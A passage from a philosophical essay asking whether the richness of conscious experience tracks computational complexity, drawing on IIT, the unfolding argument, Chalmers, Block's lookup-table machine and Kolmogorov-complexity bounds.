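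Barrett and colleagues avoid this result by describing consciousness with several numbers. They suggest using the average Φ over a period, the variation in the cause-effect structure during that period, and the complexity of the structure itself. An inactive grid would score highly only on average Φ. Its structure would be monotonous and unchanging, so its experience would be minimal however large the grid grew. Albantakis and colleagues, however, suggest that a system stuck in one state might have an experience of "pure presence". The proposal by Barrett and colleagues fits the ordinary idea of richness better, but it makes richness depend on the complexity of the cause-effect structure, and they don't specify how to measure that complexity.

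### Simulating a brain without its experience

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) point out in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* that IIT also implies that a very complicated system can lack experience entirely. Suppose a programmer simulates every neuron in a woman's brain on a conventional computer, and the simulation answers questions exactly as she would. Most computational functionalists would expect it to share her experiences. IIT, however, has to be applied to the computer's physical parts, not to the neurons it simulates.

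Vast numbers of neurons in the woman's brain act directly on one another at the same time. The computer stores the numbers that represent two connected neurons in separate parts of its memory, where they don't affect each other. A processor fetches them, does a calculation and stores the result. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a network with a similar bottleneck, in which one unit exchanges signals with all the others. Its six units split into one pair and four single units, all with a low Φ.

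In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay and his co-authors applied IIT to a simple computer that simulated a network of a few logic units. The computer reproduced all of the network's behaviour but not its cause-effect structure, regardless of which function the network computed. They concluded that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and perhaps even their individual neurons, without having an experience like that person's.

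According to IIT, the obstacle to consciousness in a computer is its organisation rather than its material. Koch wrote in 2009 that IIT does not distinguish between brains and silicon circuits, and that computers with complex enough causal relations would have some Φ. In Chalmers's thought experiment, the silicon chips that replace neurons would act directly on one another as the neurons did, so they might keep the brain's cause-effect structure. IIT can therefore be consistent with his conclusion about replacing neurons and still conflict with the functionalist view of simulation.

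Albantakis and colleagues give an even simpler example of systems that do the same thing but differ in Φ. Three devices each count eight coins and then open a gate. Each has three on-off units and passes through eight states in the same order, but the devices represent some of the counts with different on-off patterns, so their units affect one another differently. The first device has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64. The third splits into two smaller systems with low Φ values.

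If the algorithm is just the sequence of eight counts, all three devices run the same algorithm, but IIT assigns them different amounts of experience. No measure of the algorithm's complexity could explain the difference. A functionalist could reply that the algorithm should include how the three units interact, so the devices run different algorithms. This would bring functionalism closer to IIT. But anyone who specifies algorithms in such detail can no longer assume that a conventional computer simulating a brain runs the same algorithm as the brain.

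### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and his co-authors argue in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019) that no experiment could support such claims about systems that behave identically. Their argument relies on the fact that a network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one without it. For example, a device with feedback needs only one XOR gate to report whether it has received an odd or even number of pulses. The gate combines each new signal with the previous answer. An engineer can do the same job for 1,000 steps without feedback by connecting 1,000 copies of the gate in a chain. Both devices give the same answers, but in the second no signal returns to a gate it has left. Albantakis and colleagues confirm that a purely feed-forward system always has a φ of zero as a whole, and that such a system can reproduce the behaviour of a conscious one.

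Doerig and his co-authors point out that scientists test theories of consciousness against what people say and do, and a network and its unfolded version would produce the same reports and behavior. Scientists also can't settle whether the unfolded network is conscious by looking inside it, because they would first need to know which internal differences matter for consciousness. If the unfolded network's reports are good evidence, it is conscious and IIT is false. If they are not, no experiment could show that it lacks experience, and IIT's claim that it does is not scientific.

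Defenders of IIT can reply that reports are better evidence in some systems than in others. People know their own experience directly, and they have good reason to trust similar reports from others with similar brains. Scientists can develop a theory by studying sleep, anaesthesia and brain damage in humans, and then apply it to systems whose reports they have no independent reason to trust. Albantakis and colleagues describe their method similarly. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) make a related point in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*. They think behaviour and brain activity are essential evidence, but reject the assumption that science can account only for objective properties.

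This reply shows that a theory can be scientific even if scientists can't test all of its consequences. But the case for applying IIT to unfolded networks is then only as strong as the evidence for IIT in humans. Barrett and his colleagues note that the results of the most encouraging brain experiments fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably fit global workspace theory too.

A version of the problem also arises within a single brain. Suppose a neuron is silent and would stay silent for the next second. According to IIT, disabling it for that second could change the person's experience, just as fixing a unit off changed Φ in the five-unit network. But if the rest of the brain carried on as before, the person would say and do the same things, so researchers could not detect the predicted change from the person's reports.

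The unfolding argument is also a problem for functionalists who think that the algorithm matters as well as the task. Bubble sort and merge sort give the same outputs, so if two minds differed only in which one they used, no report could reveal a difference in their experience. If Doerig and his co-authors are right, researchers could never test whether a more complex algorithm brings a richer experience than a simpler one that produces the same behaviour.

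## The arguments from matching structure and from capacity

Even if no experiment can compare two algorithms that behave identically, there may be general reasons to expect experience to get richer as computation gets more complex. One is that the structure of people's experiences seems to match the structure of the information their brains process. Another is that a simple state can't contain enough information to specify a detailed experience.

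### Matching structure

Chalmers develops the argument from structure in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He uses "awareness" for information directly available to guide a person's behaviour as a whole, including what they say. In familiar cases, experience and awareness occur together, and according to his principle of structural coherence, they also have the same structure.

Chalmers's main example is colour. The colours people experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, so they form a space with three dimensions. The visual system also analyses light along three axes. Someone who knew only how the visual system processed light could therefore work out that colour experience has three dimensions. Similarly, the layout of the visual field matches spatial information in the brain, and a more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing. Chalmers thinks researchers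 might even learn something about the structure of a bat's experience this way.

The principle covers only the structure of experience, so it can't rule out that one person sees red where another sees green, but this limit matters little for richness.

Chalmers also has to show that the material of the brain makes no difference. He imagines a brain and a silicon copy with the same organisation, and supposes that one experiences red where the other experiences blue. Replacing the neurons with chips a few at a time would gradually turn the brain into the copy. Two systems along the way would differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. An engineer could take the first system and install the second system's extra chips beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience between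 red and blue, but the person could never notice because the organisation would stay the same. Chalmers considers this logically possible but too implausible to believe, and concludes that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences.

The thought experiment also applies to richness. If chips produced a poorer experience than neurons, flipping the switch might make a busy street fade to a blur while the person went on describing every shop sign. Someone who thinks the material matters can accept this. The brain's organisation determines what a person notices, so they should expect some changes in experience to go unnoticed. Chalmers replies that our own experiences might then be changing all the time without our knowledge, which he finds about as believable as the idea that the world began five minutes ago.

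His last principle is meant to explain the other two. An information space is a set of possible states together with the differences between them. A physical system embodies such a space when the differences between its states have different effects. Chalmers observes that the same space can appear in both the brain and experience, as the three-dimensional space of colours does. He suggests that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and an experiential aspect. This would explain why experience and awareness match, and why the material doesn't matter, since chips and neurons can embody the same information.

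If all information has an experiential aspect, then the more information a system processes, the more complex its experience is. Chalmers reasons from this that a mouse has a simpler experience than a human, and that a thermostat would have the simplest experience possible. He adds that fundamental properties are usually widespread, so it would be surprising if experience arose only now and then. This second point won't persuade physicalists who don't think experience is fundamental.

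### From people to thermostats

The match between colour experience and colour processing supports a link between richness and the complexity of the information available, but not between richness and the work the brain does to obtain that information, whether measured by running time or program length. One algorithm might need ten steps to compute the hue, saturation and intensity of a surface, and another might need ten million. If both make the same three numbers available, structural coherence gives no reason to expect a richer experience from the one that takes more steps.

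Chalmers also infers that because people can report the structural features of their experience, every such feature has a counterpart in awareness. Ned Block would reject this inference, since he thinks people experience more than they can report. If he is right, some of the detail in experience may match information that is never available for speech or action. Experience could still match something in the brain, but people's reports would be evidence for only part of that match.

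The mouse is an illustration, not evidence, because nobody has measured how rich a mouse's experience is and compared it with the complexity of its brain. The comparison may not have a single answer, since Birch and colleagues decline to add up richness across the senses.

Chalmers's principles also don't provide a way to rank one person's experiences by richness. An information space belongs to a system, and each experience is one point in that space. A human's space is much larger than a thermostat's, which gives some reason to expect human experience to be richer in general. But a person's space, like the set of trajectories in Fekete and Edelman's theory, stays the same when the person turns from a blank wall to a busy street. Ranking those two experiences would require a measure that applies to single points.

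The step to thermostats is the weakest. All the evidence for structural coherence comes from creatures whose brains make information available to many systems at once, such as those for speech, memory and planning. Chalmers allows that a complete theory may need a further condition to specify which information has an experiential aspect. If the condition is availability for the control of behaviour, a defender could say that a thermostat meets it, since its single piece of information controls everything it does. A critic could answer that the idea of availability applies only to a system with several parts that could use the information. The human evidence doesn't favour either reading.

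One can also accept that complexity matters while denying that simple systems have any experience. *How to think like a quantum monadologist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that every conscious state has an internal structure of some minimum complexity, although complexity doesn't cause consciousness. Very simple physical systems couldn't be in such a state, just as two points can't form a triangle. The post offers this as part of a speculative theory about quantum physics and doesn't specify the minimum. But the idea doesn't depend on quantum physics, and it shows that the human evidence is consistent with thermostats having no experience.

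### Smooth experiences and intricate brains

If the structure of experience matches the structure of brain activity, an experience that seems simple should have a simple basis. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a famous reason to doubt this in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), where he compares a ladder with a pink ice cube. A ladder is made of pieces of wood that are not themselves ladders. This isn't puzzling, because being a ladder is just having parts with suitable shapes in a suitable arrangement. Sellars proposes that every property of a system must similarly consist in the properties of its parts and the relations between them.

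The colour of the ice cube doesn't seem to fit this principle. The cube looks pink all the way through, in every region, however small. Sellars calls the colour "ultimately homogeneous". It is hard to see how any arrangement of colourless particles could add up to this kind of pink.

Descartes and others moved colour out of physical objects and into the mind. This solves the problem only if the mind isn't itself a system of particles. According to *Wilfrid Sellars' Refutation of Physical Reductive Materialism*, Sellars's argument also applies to the brain. A sense impression of pink can't be a complex state of many neurons, because only the impression is homogeneous.

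Michael Lockwood, in *The Grain Problem*, divides the difficulty into three parts. The most relevant to richness is that experience has a coarser structure than its physical basis. A note on a violin can sound flawless, yet hearing it involves messy electrical and chemical changes in billions of neurons. If richness tracked the complexity of all this activity, hearing a single steady note should be an extraordinarily rich experience.

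Lockwood also points out that the parts of a brain have positions in three-dimensional space, while a person's experience as a whole has no matching layout. Chalmers can accept this, because structural coherence concerns relations between pieces of information, not where the brain stores them. Lockwood then asks how such varied experiences could come from such uniform ingredients. Neurons in the visual and auditory areas fire in much the same way, but seeing a flash is nothing like hearing a sound. He compares getting this variety from neurons to painting a Turner sunset using only black and white. Roelofs, in *Phenomenal Blending and the Palette Problem*, follows Chalmers in calling this the palette problem. It is a serious problem for the character claim, but it matters little to the question of how much detail an experience contains.

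Functionalists can answer the example of the violin. As Lockwood explains, they compare the brain's physical activity to a computer's circuits and experience to its software, so the movement of each ion matters only if it affects the program. Lockwood rejects functionalism because he thinks it can't explain why any functional role should come with an experience. But a defender of the richness claim can use the functionalist answer without solving this problem, because they need only say that richness depends on the state of the program, which may be simple even when the state of the circuits is complex.

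This answer deals with the ions but leaves a similar problem for computation. When a sheet of white paper lies half in shadow, the lit half reflects much more light than the other. For both halves to look equally white, the visual system has to separate the colour of the paper from the lighting. The brain does extra work to arrive at a simpler description of the paper. So even within the program, the complexity of the process can differ greatly from the complexity of the result.

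Another reply is that homogeneity belongs to what a person represents, not to the state that represents it. The phrase "pink all over" describes a uniform surface, though it has separate words and letters. A brain could also represent the ice cube's colour with a short code. Roelofs notes that people can avoid expecting mind and brain to share a structure if they reduce experience to representation, or if they think experience emerges from the brain as something new. The reply about representation fits the richness claim well if complexity means the Kolmogorov complexity of the representation, because a uniform pink has a short description and seems to contain little detail.

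Some philosophers accept Sellars's conclusion but distrust his premise. *Sellars without homogeneity* calls the doctrine of homogeneity puzzling and argues, without relying on it, that physics leaves out something needed to account for colour. If that is right, a science of colourless particles is incomplete even if no experience is truly smooth. But whatever is missing would explain why pink looks pink, and it need not add any detail to the experience.

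### Complexity hidden from introspection

A defender could instead say that the violin note only seems simple. The experience may have all the complexity, but in detail too fine for introspection to detect. Lockwood considers a version of this reply that compares introspection with looking at a newspaper photograph. The photograph is a pattern of black dots, but from far enough away the eye can't pick them out, so the picture seems to contain smooth areas of grey.

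Lockwood thinks the comparison fails. A photograph looks smooth because a person sees it through a mental representation that contains less information than the photograph. When people attend to their own experience, he argues, there is no further representation between them and the experience, and a mind can't stand back from itself. If there were a further representation, we would have to explain why it seems smooth, which is the same problem again.

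Lockwood doesn't think the problem is solved by saying that experience reveals large-scale properties of the brain, either. Liquidity is a large-scale property of water that no single molecule has, but water is liquid entirely because of what its molecules do. He thinks we can pick out liquidity without noticing the molecules only because we perceive water through representations. He also considers whether separate centres of electrical activity could produce a new field that was perfectly smooth. No known field behaves this way, and he doesn't believe one exists.

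Lockwood's own tentative solution comes from quantum mechanics. The theory allows many equally valid ways of describing a physical system, and he thinks none of them captures its most basic level of structure. Experience might then reveal the brain through one particular set of measurable quantities, which a physiologist would be unlikely to choose. This is highly speculative, and he offers it only as a hint. It matters for the richness claim because experience would include a selection from what is going on in the brain, and that selection could be much simpler than the whole.

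Andrew Lee is more optimistic about hidden complexity. In *The Microstructure of Experience*, he argues that the qualities we find by introspection may consist of finer qualities that we can't introspect. He compares this to an image formed by several photographic layers. A viewer sees one picture and can't pick out the layers, but removing any of them would change how it looks. Experience might likewise have a grainy structure that matches the brain's, even though it seems continuous.

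Lee supports this with cases in which people fail to recognise the parts of their own experience. Most people would say that pain is a single feeling. But people with pain asymbolia, which is caused by damage to a brain region called the posterior insula, report feeling pain without finding it unpleasant. If they put a hand in ice water, they say the sensation is the same as before their injury, but they have no urge to take the hand out. The usual explanation is that ordinary pain has two components, the sensation and the unpleasantness. Flavour also seems simple until someone pinches their nose while eating and loses the part that comes from smell.

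Lee's other example is a mosaic of many small coloured squares. Someone who stares at its centre sees the whole mosaic, but probably can't say what colour the leftmost square looks. Lee concludes that the viewer can't identify the smaller experiences that make up the whole. This conclusion assumes that they experience each square as having a definite colour. Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher would say that the viewer experiences only a summary of the edges, so there are no detailed experiences there that they fail to identify.

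Some philosophers think hidden structure is impossible because an experience just is the way things seem. Roelofs (2020) quotes Philip Goff's view that experience could not turn out to consist of billions of tiny experiences, because it would then be very different from how it appears in introspection. Lee answers that how an experience appears can mean either what it is like, which would include any hidden qualities, or what a person judges it to be like, which can be mistaken.

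The cases of pain and flavour are good evidence that introspection misses some structure. But finding two components in pain doesn't show that the sound of a violin has billions. Lee says that his examples lie near the limit of what introspection can reveal, and that researchers don't yet have the tools to test whether experience has hidden structure. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility that the complexity of an experience matches that of the brain, but gives no positive reason to think it does.

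In *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?*, Daniel Dennett explains the apparent simplicity without any hidden experience. He argues that a smell or a colour seems impossible to analyse because the brain has only coarse access to its own activity. If our eyes were as bad at locating things as our noses are, a passing bird would make the whole sky go "all birdish", and we could not describe this quality. Music lovers and wine enthusiasts can train themselves to pick out elements of what once seemed a single quality. Dennett compares the brain's access to itself with a computer desktop, whose icons let people use the machine without knowing how it works.

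When a wine taster learns to identify more elements in a wine, those elements may already have been part of an equally rich experience before training, or training may have made the experience itself richer. Lee's view allows the first description, while someone who thinks experience contains only what a person can access would prefer the second. The taster's reports would be the same in both cases.

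Appealing to hidden complexity doesn't much help someone who thinks a state becomes conscious by being widely available in the brain. The visual system may do a great deal of processing when a person looks at a clear sky, but the information it makes available to the rest of the brain could be little more than "blue everywhere". If so, the experience of blue really is simple, because on this view the processing behind it never becomes part of the experience.

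The reply about introspection is hard to combine with Chalmers's argument. His principle of structural coherence matches the structure of experience to the structure of awareness, meaning the information available for report and control. If the experience of the violin note has structure that nobody can report or act on, awareness lacks that structure and the match fails. If the experience has no such hidden structure, the match can hold, but then most of the brain's complexity makes no difference to the richness of experience.

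### The capacity bound

The argument from capacity doesn't require any resemblance between experience and the brain. It assumes only that the computational state of a system determines its experience, and that a computer could in principle work out the experience from a description of the state. Call the rule for doing this B. The state must include enough about the program to show what the system is computing. The result is

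K(experience) ≤ K(state) + K(B) + constant

This bound follows from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, not from any discovery about brains. The shortest program that prints a complete description of the state is K(state) bits long, and the shortest program for the rule B is K(B) bits long. A short piece of code, whose length is the constant, runs the first program, gives its output to B and prints the result. Together, these three pieces form a program that prints a complete description of the experience. The shortest program that does this can't be longer, so K(experience) is at most K(state) + K(B) + the constant.

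For example, if the shortest description of a machine's state is 5,000 bits, B takes 2,000 bits, and the joining code takes 100, the machine's experience can have a complexity of at most 7,100 bits. If a full description of what it is like to see a busy street takes 50,000 bits, this machine can't have that experience in its present state.

The bound depends on how complex B is. Under a strange rule, a thermostat might have the experience of a busy street whenever it is on. The thermostat's state would add almost nothing to the right-hand side, but B would have to contain the whole description of the street. The formula alone doesn't exclude such a rule. But if one general law covers all systems and takes only 2,000 bits to write down, no thermostat can have an experience much more complex than that. Whatever the rule is, a thermostat with two possible states can have at most two different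 experiences, because the same state always produces the same experience.

Someone can resist the bound by rejecting one of its assumptions. If the brain's material adds detail to experience that the computation doesn't determine, the computational state doesn't limit richness, although the complete physical state may still limit it. If no computer could calculate the experience from the state, there is no program for B and the derivation fails. Maguire and colleagues would accept a claim of this kind about integrated experience. An experience that takes time may depend on a series of states, but one can then replace K(state) with the complexity of the series.

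For a real brain, the ceiling is probably too high to matter much. A record of which neurons in the cerebral cortex are firing could take up to 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes, which is enough to store several hundred detailed photographs. Few people would claim that a single glance at a street contains that much information, and the ceiling is the same for someone looking at a wall.

For a closed deterministic computation, by contrast, the limit can be surprisingly low. The final state of the earlier program, which ran for a trillion steps, had a complexity of at most about 11,040 bits plus a constant. If B takes 2,000 bits, an experience that depends on that complete state can't exceed about 13,040 bits plus a constant. This holds even if the program had by then simulated a detailed city with someone walking through it. An experience that depends on only part of the state could exceed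 the limit by about as many bits as it takes to specify that part. Anyone who thinks the walker's experience could be far richer than this has a reason to doubt that K measures richness, much as Finzi and colleagues had a reason, from AlphaZero, to doubt that K measures what a program has learned.

### A ceiling without a floor

The formula allows an experience to be far simpler than the state that produces it. Suppose a system's memory contains a billion random bits, and B is the rule that the system experiences a flash of light if the first bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. K(state) is about a billion bits, but the experience takes only a few bits to specify once one knows the rule. Adding another billion random bits would raise the upper limit on the experience's complexity without changing the experience.

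There is a formula for the minimum as well, but it shows why the capacity argument can't supply one:

K(experience) ≥ K(state) − K(state|experience) − constant

K(state|experience) is the amount of additional information needed to work out the state from a full description of the experience. The formula holds because a program can print the state by generating that description and adding the missing information. If the state takes a million bits and the experience leaves 995,000 of them undetermined, the formula guarantees only that the experience contains at least about 5,000 bits, and if all of them are undetermined, it gives no minimum above zero.

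So a general law would require B to preserve most of the state's complexity, or at least a steady share of it. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a different brain state need not produce a different experience. It would be surprising if every neuron that fired a millisecond late changed what a person saw. In the mouse recordings that Ji and colleagues discuss, simple patterns of activity contained almost all the information a classifier could use to identify sounds. If the remaining detail makes no difference to what a mouse hears, B does not preserve it.

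The argument therefore supports only an upper bound on the richness of experience. A ten-litre bucket can hold more water than a five-litre bucket, but it may not contain more. The entropic brain argument relies on a similarly unsupported inference from capacity to content.

### Complex processing without rich experience

The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little to experience. If richness depended on the total amount of processing, losing the cerebellum should make experience much poorer. Some people are born without one. In 2015, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman with no cerebellum. She had not walked without help until she was seven, and she was still unsteady and had slightly slurred speech. But she was alert, could answer the doctors' questions, and was married with a daughter.

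Her case doesn't show that her experience was as rich as other people's. She had never had a cerebellum, so she could not compare her experience with and without one, and the rest of her brain may have developed differently to compensate. Reports from people who lose their cerebellum as adults are better evidence, although a modest loss of detail might not show up in them. This evidence counts strongly against the idea that richness rises in proportion to the number of active neurons.

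The cerebellum is weaker evidence against other measures of complexity. Much of it repeats the same small circuit, and a short description can cover many copies, so the cerebellum could be simpler than its number of neurons suggests. But each copy has its own activity and has been shaped by its own learning, so a full description of the cerebellum's state might still take billions of bits. Nobody has measured the cerebellum's Kolmogorov complexity, and nobody could prove that it is high.

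Unconscious perception supports the same point within a single act of seeing. In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues asked people to decide whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before each number, they flashed another one for 43 milliseconds, with random letters before and after it so that people didn't see it. People answered faster when the hidden number and the visible one were on the same side of 5. Their brains must have identified the hidden number and worked out roughly how large it was without the people being conscious of it.

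Another example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the main visual area of the cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess where a light is or which way something is moving there, some of them do much better than chance. Critics suspect that these people have some faint vision that they are reluctant to call seeing. If so, blindsight shows only that visual processing can occur with very poor experience, not that it can occur with none.

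Complex processing can also go unnoticed in ordinary conversation, not just in unusual patients or experiments with brief flashes. Someone who hears "the dog that chased the cat was barking" knows at once that the dog was barking, not the cat. Working this out requires analyzing the sentence's grammar, but the listener is normally conscious only of the words and their meaning. A longer and more complicated analysis need not make the sentence feel richer.

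### Counting only the right part

A defender can reply that none of this processing was of the right kind. Chalmers's account suggests a way to identify the right kind, since he takes the most direct physical correlate of consciousness to be the process that makes information available for global control. In global workspace theory, for example, the meaning of a sentence would reach the workspace, while its grammar would stay in a specialised unconscious processor. Most of the cerebellum's work would also stay outside the workspace. Richness could then track the complexity of the information in the workspace, however complex the brain's other processing was.

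This is a reasonable reply, because few people meant that every process in the brain contributes to experience. But the revised claim no longer implies that making a computation more complex will tend to make its experience richer, since all the added complexity might go into processes that stay unconscious. The fact that a human brain processes more information overall than a mouse brain also doesn't show that the human has a richer experience. One would have to compare the information that each brain makes widely available.

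The reply also needs a way to identify the right part. Global workspace theory identifies it by what information the brain broadcasts, and integrated information theory by which set of units has the highest φ. Complexity can't determine which criterion is correct, because a complex process may fall outside the identified part and a simple one may fall inside it. The correct criterion will explain why some information is conscious at all, while complexity will at most explain how much detail that information contains.

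If researchers identify the part by asking people what they experienced, they risk building the answer into the test, as they would if they chose a smoothing function to fit what people notice. To avoid this, they would need to identify the part in advance, perhaps from its connections or from how widely its signals spread.

Even a successful test would link richness to the information in the workspace, and not to the complexity of the algorithm that produced it.

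## Thought experiments that change the program

When a person looks at something new, many things in the brain change besides the complexity of its computation. Philosophers have therefore imagined swapping one program for another while the behaviour stays the same. The unfolding argument implies that nobody could test which program has the richer experience, but these thought experiments still show which measures of complexity lead to predictions that few people would accept.

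### Lookup tables

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation by looking up its replies instead of working them out. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's replies make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each later remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. Another version stores the conversations as a tree and follows one branch.

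Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He says the machine's processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, is the reason it lacks intelligence. Block's argument is about intelligence, but one can ask the same question about experience.

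A smaller table is easier to analyse. Suppose it lists a one-bit answer for every possible input of 1,000 bits. It has 2^1000 rows, or about 10^301, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the answers came from coin tosses, the table's Kolmogorov complexity would be about 2^1000 bits. But suppose each answer records whether the input contains an odd number of 1s. A program of a few hundred bits could go through the inputs in order, work out each answer and print the whole table. In general, if f is the function that the table records,

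K(table) ≤ K(f) + K(1,000) + constant

where K(1,000) is only about ten bits plus a small constant. The same goes for Aunt Bertha. If a program of ten billion bits could simulate her side of any conversation, a slightly longer program could print her entire table.

Replacing a calculation with a table therefore affects different measures differently. Storage grows enormously, while K hardly changes. The number of steps per answer can fall sharply, because a machine can find the right row by following a tree through 1,000 branchings, however long the original calculation took. If that calculation was long, the table is also logically deep, since any short program that generates it has to do the calculation for every row.

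If richness tracks storage space, the table has a far richer experience than Aunt Bertha. If it tracks the program's K, their experiences are about equally rich. If it tracks running time, the table's experience is much poorer, as most people would expect.

People also use lookup tables. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind? (2021)* describes a woman who computes something faster because she knows a value by heart. Someone who remembers that 17 × 23 is 391 probably has a less detailed experience than someone who works it out, who must keep several intermediate results in mind. This fits the prediction based on running time, but it fits equally well with the view that the richness of experience depends only on the information a person is aware of.

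A defender who prefers K can apply it to the machine's activity instead of its stored table. During a conversation, only the machine's place in the tree changes. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 possible conversations, based on 100 sentences with 10^15 possibilities each. Picking out one conversation takes about 5,000 bits, so the machine's changing state is very simple compared with a brain's. But the defender then has to explain why the unread rows of the table don't count. They determine what the machine would have said to a different remark, and on Chalmers's account of implementation, what a system would have done is part of what it computes.

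Another possible answer is that nobody could build the machine. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson points out that the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A critic could use the table to argue that passing such a test requires no intelligence. Someone could then reply, using Aaronson's point, that this argument doesn't cover a program that passes without exponential resources. Nobody has proved that a program can't do much better than the table.

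Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This reply has less force against the claim that richness tracks complexity. If that claim describes a correlation in human brains or a law of nature, it doesn't cover physically impossible machines. Only someone who identifies richness with complexity has to say what such a machine would experience.

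### Padding and optimising

Programmers can also change a program's complexity without replacing it with a table. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, notes that they can always add steps that cancel out, such as subtracting one and then adding it back. Suppose a computer simulates a woman's brain, and a programmer inserts this pair of steps after every original step. The program then takes three times as many steps but computes the same function. Its shortest description grows by perhaps a few dozen bits, since one instruction covers all the insertions.

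If richness were proportional to running time, this edit would make the woman's experience three times as rich, even though she would give the same reports and form the same memories as before. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* appeals to the principle that what matters is whether someone can tell two situations apart "from the inside", which would mean the padding makes no difference. Lee would not accept this principle as a general test, because he thinks experience can have structure that introspection misses. Still, it would be surprising if subtracting one and adding it back produced such structure.

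Measuring the shortest program that does the same job excludes padding, but it can also exclude computation that may matter to experience. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, compares two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else. The other runs a long test of whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. The two machines compute the same function, so the shortest program is the same for both. If the prime tester had a mind, this measure would leave out everything that went on in it.

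Chalmers generalizes this argument. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Any two automata with the same inputs and outputs both implement the same simpler automaton, which also has those inputs and outputs. If any structure beyond the simpler automaton is irrelevant, then any two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. Chalmers concludes that functionalists who reject this result must either deny that the extra structure is irrelevant or stop using finite-state automata to describe minds.

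A defender of the richness claim therefore needs a rule for which steps to ignore. The rule could ignore steps that cancel out or whose results the program never uses, but keep every intermediate result that affects what happens next. This would remove the padding and still distinguish bubble sort from merge sort. It would also remove the prime test, which seems acceptable because the test's result affects nothing. No general method can find every removable step in every program, but a law of nature could still depend on a quantity that nobody can calculate.

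The rule doesn't help when each version uses all of its steps. Block describes one computer that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every elementary particle in their body, another that simulates their neurons, and a third that simulates their psychology. All three would behave as the person does. The first performs by far the most computation, so if richness tracked running time, it should have the richest experience. Block doubts that it would even be intelligent, because it is only "computing elementary particle trajectories". A defender could say that the first two computers carry out the psychological computation as part of a larger one, and that only the psychological computation counts, but they would need a reason to choose that level of description.

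Rewriting the program can also distort the measures that researchers use on brains. Suppose the programmer changes the program so that it scrambles every number in memory with a pseudorandom key, unscrambles each one when it is needed, and scrambles the result. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of the memory would rise almost to the maximum, because a compressor couldn't detect the pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity would rise only by the length of the key and the scrambling rule. A defender who uses Kolmogorov complexity can say that the woman's experience is about as rich as before, but one who treats Lempel-Ziv complexity as richness itself must say that it has become much richer.

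### Small networks

If a theory links consciousness to a kind of processing, one can look for the smallest system that does it. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, claim that for every current model, a tiny network meets the conditions but nobody would want to call it conscious. If feedback is enough for consciousness, two neurons connected to each other are conscious. Another model requires a competition in which one signal wins and sustains itself, and seven neurons are enough for that. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, later made arguments from small and large networks one of their tests for theories of consciousness, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020).

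Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no obvious reason why this network should be more capable of consciousness than a line of three. This can be consistent with the claim that richness tracks complexity, because a repetitive network of any length has a short description, though the activity of a long line could still be complex.

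Herzog and colleagues then consider theories that require complexity. In 1998, Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure that is high when a group of neurons interact strongly with one another, have only weak links to the rest of the network, and can enter many different states. Herzog and colleagues design a high-scoring network of nine neurons in three groups of three. Each neuron's state has p bits. The neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, and so on, halving the time at each step. They settle all p bits in under 200 milliseconds, however large p is, so increasing p can raise the network's score without limit.

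A requirement of high Kolmogorov complexity is harder to meet this way. If each neuron is simply on or off, the state of nine neurons takes at most nine bits to specify, plus a constant. The state can become complex only if p is large, and then each "neuron" is no longer a simple device. The time limit also becomes unrealistic, since with p = 20 the last vote would take about 0.2 microseconds, and a real neuron takes thousands of times longer to fire once.

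A small network's activity over time can still look complex. Herzog and colleagues mention that three neurons, each following a single equation, can behave chaotically. A recording of them could be irregular enough to have high Lempel-Ziv complexity, even though a short program could reproduce it from a short description of the starting state. A defender who relied on this measure would have to say that three neurons could have a rich experience.

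A defender can also accept that small networks have experience, since the richness claim doesn't require a threshold. Two neurons would then have an experience with almost nothing in it. Herzog and colleagues object that this leaves unclear how experiences combine. If someone connects two conscious networks of three neurons each, the result might be one experience, two, or a new one for every loop. Complexity alone can't determine which, because one can calculate it for each network, for both together, or for any other group of neurons.

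### A short program that runs every program

The reverse problem arises when a very simple program contains something complicated. One such program would run every possible program. In the first round it would run one step of the first program on a list, in the second round one step each of the first two, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. The instructions might take only a few thousand bits. If computational functionalism is true and some program produces the experience of a busy street, then this experience occurs somewhere in the run.

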